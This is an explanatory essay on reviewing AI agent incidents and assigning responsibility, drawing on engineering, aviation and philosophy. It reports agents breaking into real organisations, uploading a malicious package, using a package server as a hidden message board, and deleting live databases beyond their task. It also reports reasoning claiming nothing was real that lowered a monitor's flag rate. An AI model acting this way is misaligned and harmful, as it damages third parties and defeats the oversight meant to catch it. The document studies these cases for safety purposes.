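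Developers have begun to look in a model's internal workings for unspoken awareness of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that signs of this awareness in Anthropic's audits appeared connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company's report gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

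A model's suspicion that a replay is fake can distort the results in either direction. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave unusually well. If it thinks the whole world around it is fake, it may behave worse than it would with real people, because it sees no one to hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of the main replay, since they could hardly fault a model for correctly calling the maintainer simulated.

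This problem affects conclusions about Mythos 5 less than those about its successors. Mythos 5 considered whether the results of its commands were simulated in only 9% of replays of the incident, so it was one of the easier models to test. Future failures may be harder to investigate if newer models keep getting better at noticing simulations.

### From a tendency to one decision

Järviniemi and colleagues make a strong case that Mythos 5 tended to continue attacks like this one and that correcting its information about the target would not have been enough to stop it. This counts against an innocent misunderstanding as the full explanation. It is weaker evidence about how the attack began, because the replays started after the agent had opened a GitHub account, posted a malicious request and written a list of next steps that included the code change. The replays therefore measured whether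 the agent would abandon a plan it had already adopted. XenoSpectrum's summary of the two October studies reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that agents almost never stopped once they had begun. An experiment that started before Mythos 5 chose the project would give better evidence about the original decision.

The separate questions are also an imperfect guide to what the agent considered. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person draws attention to a possibility that the agent may never raise while working on its task, even if it would answer correctly when asked. In the replays, models wrote about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model, so many attacks showed no sign that the agent had considered it. Negligence would describe those runs better than malice, if either word suits a model. Researchers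 could test this by leaving the question and the model's answer in its record and letting it continue. If the attacks mostly stopped, inattention would be the better explanation.

No number of replays can show what happened inside the model between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, so even in the original conditions the model usually stayed within limits. But knowing the model's tendency to take such actions is enough to decide whether to give it internet access again.

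The origin of the tendency is less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks even when it did so by drawing false conclusions, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect. Testing the idea would mean training similar models with different rewards and giving them the same exercises, which Anthropic is best placed to do.

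## How should an incident review work when there is no single root cause?

An *incident review* is an organised inquiry after a failure into what happened, why, and what to change. Companies and regulators often want it to find a *root cause*, a single underlying fault that explains the incident. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, though *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that the EU had not described how to do one. The UK AI Security Institute found several conditions behind the Mythos 5 attack, none of which explained the rest. Researchers who study accidents in older industries have argued since the 1980s that it is normal for an accident to have several causes like this.

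### The case against a root cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), starting from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves in their pipes closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open. A control-room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water.

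Perrow thought that some accidents of this kind will happen, however carefully people work, in any system with two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, where parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, where one event follows another so quickly that there is little time to step in. An extra safety device may prevent some accidents, but it is also another part that can interact with the others.

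OpenAI's package server, which agents turned into a message board and a route to the internet, is a good example of interactive complexity. But the coupling was much looser than in a reactor. The agents used the board for more than two days before they broke into Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI had time to intervene. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) predicts a case closer to Perrow's. Hochstein expects that companies will let agents repair outages on their own and that an agent will eventually meet a fault it can't handle and make it worse. The engineers who take over would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's repairs at once.

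Perrow's theory can also excuse too much. In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that a relief valve had stuck open at another American plant, Davis-Besse, in 1977, and operators there had made a similar mistake. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. On this view, the accident had a fairly ordinary explanation: the industry failed to pass on what it knew.

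In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the anaesthetist Richard Cook wrote that complex systems always contain faults and keep running because people and safeguards compensate. A disaster, he argued, requires several faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. He therefore called it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, and thought that people do so because they need to blame something specific.

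Cook's description fits the refund case with one out-of-date source, where the source, the checker and the employee all had to fail. It fits less well when both sources are out of date, because then neither source's failure is necessary. Necessary conditions also don't all deserve equal attention. The customer's request was necessary too, but refusing to take requests would not be a sensible fix.

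### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for reviewing accidents without looking for a root cause. It treats an accident as a failure of control. A *controller* may be a person, a program or a regulator. It gives commands, receives feedback, and acts on what it believes about the thing it controls. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) sets out five steps:

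1. Define the system, the loss, and the limits that should have prevented the loss. Record the events without judging anyone, and note the questions they raise.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they get.
3. For each controller, ask what it was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, and why that made sense given its situation and beliefs.
4. Look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
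5. Recommend changes, assign someone to each, and check later whether they worked.

The deletion of PocketOS's database shows what the third step can bring out.

| Controller | Responsibility | What went wrong | Why it may have seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding agent | Change only the test copy | Deleted the live volume | The live and test volumes had the same name |
| PocketOS | Keep powerful keys out of the agent's reach | Left one in an unrelated file | The founder had made the key only to manage web domains |
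| Railway | Protect customers from accidental deletion | Deleted the volume at once | The request had a valid key and looked like one from an automated script |

At the fourth step, a reviewer would notice that Railway's protection against mistakes covered people who used its dashboard but not programs that used its API. Coding agents made that gap more dangerous, even though Railway had changed nothing. A full review would also examine Cursor and Anthropic, because the makers of an agent influence which commands it runs without asking.

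CAST has drawbacks. It takes many interviews, and it has no obvious stopping point because every controller has another one above it. Two reviewers may draw different control structures and reach different conclusions, much as two suppliers could choose different causal models of the refund. With an AI agent, the third step depends on the agent's beliefs, which a reviewer can only infer from its written reasoning and behaviour.

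### Knowing how it ended

People who know what happened next struggle to answer Leveson's question about why an action made sense at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this difficulty in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students short accounts of events they knew little about, such as fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing which had happened. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, then asked them for the same estimates.

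Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate rose from 21% to 38%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated its probability. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a small to moderate effect on average.

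The same bias could distort how a reviewer judges OpenAI's staff, who found agents using the package server as a message board on 27 June 2026 and advised that the test did not need to stop. Their advice may have been a mistake, and it looks like an obvious one after the attack on Hugging Face. A fair reviewer would want to know how many similar alerts the staff had dealt with that month and how many had come to nothing.

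Reviewers can reduce hindsight bias, though probably not remove it. Slovic and Fischhoff found in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977) that it shrank when people had to explain how the opposite result could have happened. A company could also give the records leading up to a decision to engineers who know nothing about the incident, mixed with records from days when nothing went wrong, and ask what they would have done. The same check would be useful for AI judges, whose input usually shows that the run failed. If a judge finds equally serious mistakes in successful runs, it has probably not found the cause of the failure.

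### In defence of root-cause analysis

Engineers who look for root causes often mean something more modest than the idea Cook criticizes. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google engineers, defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event won't happen again in the same way. Under this definition, an incident can have several root causes, so reviewers don't have to claim that one fault explains everything, but they must name something that somebody can repair. If a review ends with a list of 15 contributing conditions, each team may assume that another team will act.

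A long list of conditions can also hide the one that mattered most. When Claude gave bad answers in August 2025, Anthropic rightly mentioned that noisy benchmarks, privacy rules and the use of several kinds of chip had made the problem harder to find. But one of the three bugs was a faulty shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which would have kept producing wrong answers until engineers stopped using it. Giving all these conditions equal weight would have been less accurate than calling the shortcut a root cause.

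Root-cause analysis does not always lead to a decision or a good repair. *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses from eight years at an American teaching hospital. Only 106 proposed any solution. Of the 731 solutions proposed, 20% were training and 15% were reminders of existing policy. Both are usually weak remedies because they depend on people remembering them. The same kinds of event kept happening. One hospital's record can't show what would have happened without the analyses, but it suggests that labelling something the "root cause" does little by itself to prevent a recurrence.

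Ranking the conditions matters more. The reviewer can ask how much each change would reduce the risk, how sure she is, and what the change would cost, then assign each of the top changes to a named person with a deadline. Supporters of both approaches could accept that list, whatever they call the first item.

### Blameless review and the aviation model

A reviewer depends on accounts from people who may have made mistakes. John Allspaw, then a senior engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, explained in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) why his company did not punish engineers for honest accounts of what they had done, seen and expected. An engineer who fears punishment leaves out the details that would explain the mistake, so the conditions that led to it remain and someone else makes the same mistake.

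Aviation separates finding facts from assigning fault more formally. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for accident investigation, makes prevention the only purpose of an inquiry and excludes blame and liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but courts may admit its investigators' factual reports. An injured passenger can therefore use the facts but has to prove fault without the NTSB's accident report, and an airline can cooperate knowing that the report can't be used against it in such a lawsuit.

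The NTSB names a probable cause and contributing factors, as it did after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. It also relies on engineers from the companies involved, who take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best. This creates a conflict of interest, but the board leads the inquiry, can compel companies to produce evidence, keeps their lawyers and insurers out, and decides what to publish.

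Some doctors have argued that hospitals took blamelessness too far. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost wrote in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that a hospital should penalise staff who persistently ignore a reasonable rule, such as washing their hands, once it has made the rule easy to follow. Senior people may also hide behind a principle meant to protect junior ones. For example, a review may correctly conclude that the process failed but leave out that a director chose to skip a check to meet a deadline.

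Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests built by a contractor, Irregular. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That was better than blaming the contractor, but the paper attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two firms and does not specify whose job it was to check it.

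A review can record each important decision, the role of the person who made it and the information that person had, and still protect honest reporting by leaving any punishment to a separate process.

### A framework for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adapts ideas from aviation and other safety-critical fields. It sorts possible causes into three kinds.

| Kind of factor | What it covers |
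|---|---|
| System | Training data and human feedback; learning methods; standing instructions; *scaffolding*, the code that connects a model to users and tools |
| Context | How someone defined the task; which tools the agent had and how well they worked; the information it could reach |
| Cognition | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting |

System and contextual factors make an incident possible, and a cognitive error comes just before it. Suppose a coding agent has to add Stripe payments to a website. It makes an error of observation if it overlooks an existing payment route and builds a duplicate, and an error of understanding if it doesn't grasp that a subscription charges customers repeatedly. It might also decide to build its own form for card details when Stripe offers a safer one, or carry out a good plan badly by leaving out error-handling code. "Cognitive" here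 describes the agent's behavior and doesn't assume a humanlike mind.

The categories overlap. A badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but it also specifies the task. Under the framework, reviewers choose whichever category best helps someone find a fix. The categories also help reviewers form suspicions they can test. In the Mythos 5 attack, for example, an error of understanding would mean that the model mistook a real programmer for a simulated one, and an error of decision that it attacked despite knowing the programmer was real. The institute used replays to try to distinguish the two.

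The AI framework's three categories have no obvious place for a manager who approves a risky test. The aviation scheme that partly inspired the framework has one, because its highest level covers organisational influences. A reviewer who used only the AI framework might describe the agent in detail and say little about the company, so it would be sensible to combine it with something like CAST.

The framework also lists the records a reviewer needs, and separates those every incident report should contain from those companies should keep in case investigators ask for them.

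| Records | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts with no sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation; settings such as temperature and random seed | Training methods and data; evaluation results; a log of changes for each version; in severe cases, access to the code and the model itself |
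| Tools | Name and version; permitted actions; instructions; access requirements; data collected about the user | Each attempted action and its result; how the agent got access; the tool's state before, during and after; errors |

Lawyers may discourage companies from keeping some of these records, because it is unclear how a court would treat them. Giving the records to a regulator does not guarantee a good analysis either. The paper notes that the few people allowed to see confidential records may lack the expertise to interpret them, and that outsiders could not check their work.

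### METR's proposal and the dispute over independence

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed outside investigations of such incidents. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones.

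Investigators would ask which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. To trace the behaviour's origins, investigators would ask whether particular training runs rewarded it and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also ask whether the company's planned remedy would work.

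Answering these questions requires a lot of access. METR asks for complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. It also wants to search the training data with AI classifiers to see how often similar incidents occurred there. For the most thorough inquiries, developers would remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

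Wijk and colleagues got much less than this at OpenAI, with six days on site and no access to the main model. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), six of their seven questions followed METR's framework and OpenAI added the other. They had no mandate to ask whether the behaviour had occurred elsewhere or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Critics objected that a company that chooses the questions, the dates and the redactions can take credit for independent scrutiny without facing much of it. Investigators who hope to be invited back may also hesitate to offend the company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, argued that society should not rely on companies to invite investigators.

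METR's other work shows how much the terms can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

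Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as employees. The Hugging Face incident arose during development, so outsiders who test only the finished model would have been too late. Apollo has taken steps to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about timing is sound. Evaluators would still need the company's consent for this access, whereas the NTSB can require access without consent.

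The main reply to the critics is that limited access now is better than waiting for a law. The investigators at OpenAI corrected Hugging Face's account of the agents' motives, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first set of transcripts proved inadequate.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR in August, its staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious.

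METR's agreement to investigate these four incidents is broader than the one at OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information under it. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic announced the agreement in September, and METR appears to have published no findings by early December. The work may be taking longer than eight weeks, as METR's own proposal suggests it would.

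### Reporting without a proven cause

Anthropic's accounts of its incidents show how a review can go wrong when it mixes what happened with why it happened. In July, Anthropic could establish most of the sequence, from prompts that incorrectly described the models as having no internet access to 15 real systems installing a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The company added that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation.

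A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed both operational security and the models' tendencies. After a longer study, Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. The July report's account of the sequence of events needed little correction. Anthropic would have had less to withdraw if the report had presented its explanation separately, as one of several, with a stated level of confidence.

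A reviewer's statement of confidence is most useful when readers know what the words mean. American intelligence agencies, for example, use "likely" for a probability between 55% and 80%. A reviewer should also say what evidence would change her mind. Anthropic's later study did this fairly well by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with the evidence changed.

| Possible explanation | What we would expect if it were right | What the reruns showed |
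|---|---|---|
| The model mistook the internet for a simulation | Clearer signs that it was real would stop the attack | Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| The model thought it had permission to attack a real company | Signs that it had no permission would stop the attack | Opus 4.7 attacked much less often |
| The model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue | The same model would judge the evidence better without the history of the task | Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system |

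The results suggest that different explanations fit different models, which a search for one root cause of "the Claude incidents" would have obscured. In the third incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, and in July Anthropic took some encouragement from this. But when its researchers restarted the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time, so the original outcome had been unusually good. Anthropic was testing its own models, so outside confirmation would help, and it has published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to study.

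Some fixes work whichever explanation is correct. Disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have prevented all the incidents, whether the models were confused, biased or reckless. This makes tests less realistic, but reviewers can recommend it without first determining why the models acted as they did. A prompt that states which systems are off limits is easy to write and worth adding, but it helps only as far as the model follows it.

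Monitoring depends more on the explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the reasoning contained repeated claims that nothing was real. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. A company that accepted the July explanation might have kept a monitor that relied on the model's own account of its actions.

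Retraining is the fix that depends most on knowing the cause. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The bias did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that this stage of training did not directly reward it. More training aimed at good conduct reduced the bias on a separate test. A reviewer can still recommend that training, as long as she calls it an experiment and says who will check the results and when. The test machines should stay offline in the meantime.

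## Who is responsible when nobody can be shown to have caused the harm?

An incident review can recommend taking test machines offline without settling why a model misbehaved. The people whose systems the model broke into will still want to know who has to explain what happened and who has to pay. In ordinary speech, "responsible" can mean having to explain, having to pay, or having caused the harm, so people can easily assume that nobody has to answer for a failure until someone proves its cause.

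### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the shop's refund agents wrongly refuse a customer $300, and the shop has deleted the records. Nobody can find out whether the mistake came from an old policy, the checking agent or the employee who approved the refusal.

| Kind | Question | Does the answer depend on proving the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose act or omission helped to produce the refusal? | Yes |
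| Blame | Who acted wrongly, when she could have known and done better? | Yes for the refusal itself, but not for careless conduct that someone can prove separately |
| Duty to explain | Who must account for the decisions and records in her charge? | No |
| Duty to repair | Who must make good the customer's loss? | Not always, since a promise or a role can be enough |

The shop owes the customer $300 because it sold her the goods and promised to take them back. The shop's manager can explain why she let agents decide on refunds and why the shop kept no records. If she turned off logging to save a few dollars, she may deserve blame for that, whatever went wrong with the refund. The missing records only prevent people from establishing who caused the refusal and blaming them for it.

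A person can also cause harm without deserving blame. An engineer who corrects a badly calibrated signal may make another team's model worse, but if she could not have known that the other team used the signal, she did nothing wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay leaves out much of what matters. For example, a company might pay a victim quickly to avoid explaining anything.

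### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a version of this problem in government, which he called the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Two common responses are to hold the person at the top responsible or to hold the whole group responsible. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. The person at the top may have had no way of knowing about the decision, and blaming the whole group treats an official who objected like one who went along.

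Thompson preferred to judge each person by what she contributed and whether she acted willingly and knowingly. He then examined the excuses officials give, including that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway. In the refund case with two out-of-date sources, each supplier could use this excuse, since the other's old policy would have led to the same payment. If the excuse worked, neither would have to answer for neglecting its copy. Thompson did not think the excuse was enough to clear an official, and the refund case suggests he was right.

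His approach still needs evidence about individuals, which is often unavailable after an AI system fails. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) put more weight on assigning people in advance to find and correct defects in how an organisation works. This makes the evidence easier to get. It may be impossible to show which document misled an agent in March, but it should be easy to find out whether the person assigned to review the documents in February did so.

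The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of "many hands" to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had errors, and its manufacturer had left out hardware safety locks found on earlier models. Besides many hands, Nissenbaum identified three barriers to accountability: developers treated bugs as unavoidable, people blamed the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

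Her point about bugs fits language models well. A company can be asked to defend the decision to use a model where a mistake would do serious harm, even if it can truthfully say that every model makes mistakes and that nobody could have prevented this particular one.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Thompson assumed that the people involved were capable of bearing responsibility, even if it was hard to divide among them. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to bear it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

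1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not a suitable bearer of responsibility either, so nobody is responsible.

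Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, so society would have to face the gap.

The premise about control is too strong if it requires people to predict each action. A dog owner can't predict which visitor her dog will bite, but she should keep it on a lead if it has already bitten two. Similarly, a company that lets a coding agent delete live data knows that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing, even though it can't predict which command will do the damage.

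Matthias's argument works better for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect. Before researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, few people would have predicted that this training would make it give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. A developer who caused this by accident would have had a good excuse then, but a much weaker one after the results were published in 2025. This kind of responsibility gap can therefore close as people learn.

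In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, the philosopher Königs challenges those who worry about the gap to say more precisely when it occurs and to show why it would be bad. Königs examines two worries, one about harmful consequences and one about the laws of war, and thinks neither should trouble us much. This optimism about consequences is reasonable if someone still compensates victims and has a reason to prevent the next failure. Where neither is true, the lack of a responsible person matters because a company can leave others to bear the losses from the risks it takes.

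Daniel Tigard rejects Matthias's conclusion altogether. He argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, which include judging someone's character, demanding reasons and imposing consequences. If one of these doesn't fit a case, another may. People can demand reasons from a developer who did not foresee a failure, and they can correct the system. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible in any sense. It helps the victim less, because retraining a model doesn't compensate her or give her anyone to argue with.

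A more detailed reply comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, who divide the problem into four:

- **Culpability:** no person deserves blame for the outcome.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot understand or explain their own part in it.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot give citizens an adequate account of a decision.
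- **Active responsibility:** people do not know, or do not care enough about, what they should be doing to prevent harm.

Matthias's argument, even if sound, establishes only the culpability gap. The other three responsibility gaps have ordinary remedies, such as training, record-keeping and clear duties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing systems so that they respond to the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both the system and her duties towards it.

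A person may be fully to blame for a failure even if nobody can prove it, so missing evidence needs to be treated as a separate problem. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single idea of a gap with two, *epistemic responsibility gaps* and *control misalignments*. Better logs can help when the difficulty is finding out who was responsible, but when the people who should have controlled a system did not, logs can only reveal the problem.

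John Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator, any decision does serious harm, and letting a machine decide may spare a doctor a terrible burden. But Danaher also distinguishes several kinds of gap, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, including one where nobody can give a public account of a harm. A family might accept that no doctor was to blame and still want to know how the machine chose. Most failures in this field involve no tragic choice. Nobody gained anything from the deletion of PocketOS's database, for example.

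### When the nearest person takes the blame

The public and the courts often find someone to blame, and it may be the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving automated systems and how the press covered them. Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and harms the person closest to it.

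Aviation law encourages people to blame the human operator, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots responsible for its operation throughout, and courts have upheld this. The advantage of the rule is that everybody knows in advance who must answer for a failure. It becomes unfair when people treat the pilots' legal duty as proof that they had real control.

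An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applied Elish's idea to the backup driver of an Uber test car. The car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

The NTSB found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed its software to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The company had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system and, some months earlier, had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela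 Vasquez, was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The table sets the findings NTSB published beside what happened to each party.

| Party | Finding | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backup driver | Probable cause: did not monitor the road or the automated system because her phone distracted her | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' supervised probation |
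| Uber | Contributing: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, too little done about their complacency, all due to an inadequate safety culture | Prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability in 2019; private settlement with relatives in 2018 |
| Arizona's transport department | Contributing: insufficient oversight of testing | No criminal charge |
| Elaine Herzberg | Contributing: crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | – |

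Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, calls the division between probable cause and contributing factors "highly surprising". The NTSB accepted that even short periods of watching an automated car make people less alert and slower to react. If inattention is a predictable result of the job Uber designed, it seems odd to treat the inattention as the main cause and the design as secondary. The best reply is that Vasquez did more than lose concentration, because she chose to stream a show and could have avoided doing so.

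Many of these conditions probably pass the but-for test. An attentive driver would have had time to brake, and Volvo's simulations suggested that its own system would have avoided the collision in most variations. So causation alone does not explain why only the driver faced charges.

Under Thompson's approach, an investigator would look for the people at Uber who removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's automatic braking, and ask what they knew. The prosecutor's decision about the company does not settle what they knew. Matthias's argument hardly applies, because leaving jaywalkers out of a road car's software is an ordinary, foreseeable design mistake. On Elish's view, the driver absorbed blame that belonged partly to Uber. The driver may have deserved some blame and still received too much. The safety board partly met the duty to explain, and Uber's settlement partly met the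 duty to repair, though the settlement was private and added nothing to the public explanation.

The records may have influenced who faced charges. A camera inside the car filmed the driver's face for the whole trip, so prosecutors could see where she was looking. Nothing comparable recorded the decisions at Uber, which were spread over months and several teams. Companies that monitor their front-line staff more closely than their managers will tend to produce more evidence about the staff.

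### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

The dispute over Amazon's coding agent Kiro involves a much smaller harm but a similar division of blame. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* describes a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 that four anonymous sources linked to Kiro deleting an environment. Employees said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their users, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

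Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The accounts also differ over a second outage. The Financial Times reported that employees had linked an earlier disruption to another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Both sides seem to accept that something happened, but disagree about which part of the company it affected.

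TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* points out that Amazon never published its internal report on the December incident, so outsiders cannot settle what Kiro did. In its public reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon argued that any tool could have caused the same problem, which shows that the permissions mattered. But the agent's choice may also have mattered, since a more cautious agent, or a person, might have used the same permissions to make a smaller repair.

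Amazon had a duty to explain and repair the failure whichever account of the cause was right, because it built the agent, employed the engineer, set the permissions and ran the service. According to the Financial Times, it had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Its remedies, which included mandatory peer review and staff training, applied to more people than the one engineer who might be blamed for "user error".

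The label would matter far more if the engineer had worked for a customer. "User error" would leave the customer with the loss, while "AI error" would give the customer a reason to seek payment from Amazon. A company that sells an agent should therefore not decide alone which label is correct.

### When poor records pay

If a company has to answer only for failures that someone can trace to it, it gains from making them hard to trace. Suppose a company's agents cause one failure a year, which costs customers $100,000. With good logs, the customers can prove the company's part in 80% of cases, and with poor logs in only 20%. Good logs cost $10,000 a year. The company's expected yearly costs are then

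- good logs: 0.8 × $100,000 + $10,000 = $90,000
- poor logs: 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000

Good logs might prevent some failures, but they would have to prevent seven in eight to save the company money. If the company had to pay for every failure of its agents, even when nobody could trace the cause, good logs would have to prevent only one in ten.

Real companies have other reasons to keep records. Engineers need them for repairs, customers may insist on them, and a company can use a good log to clear itself of blame. It is hard to say how often companies keep worse records to avoid blame, since a company that did so would probably leave no proof. The reported changes to an Amazon document show how ambiguous the evidence can be.

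In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a document prepared for an internal meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) credits CNBC with the same finding.

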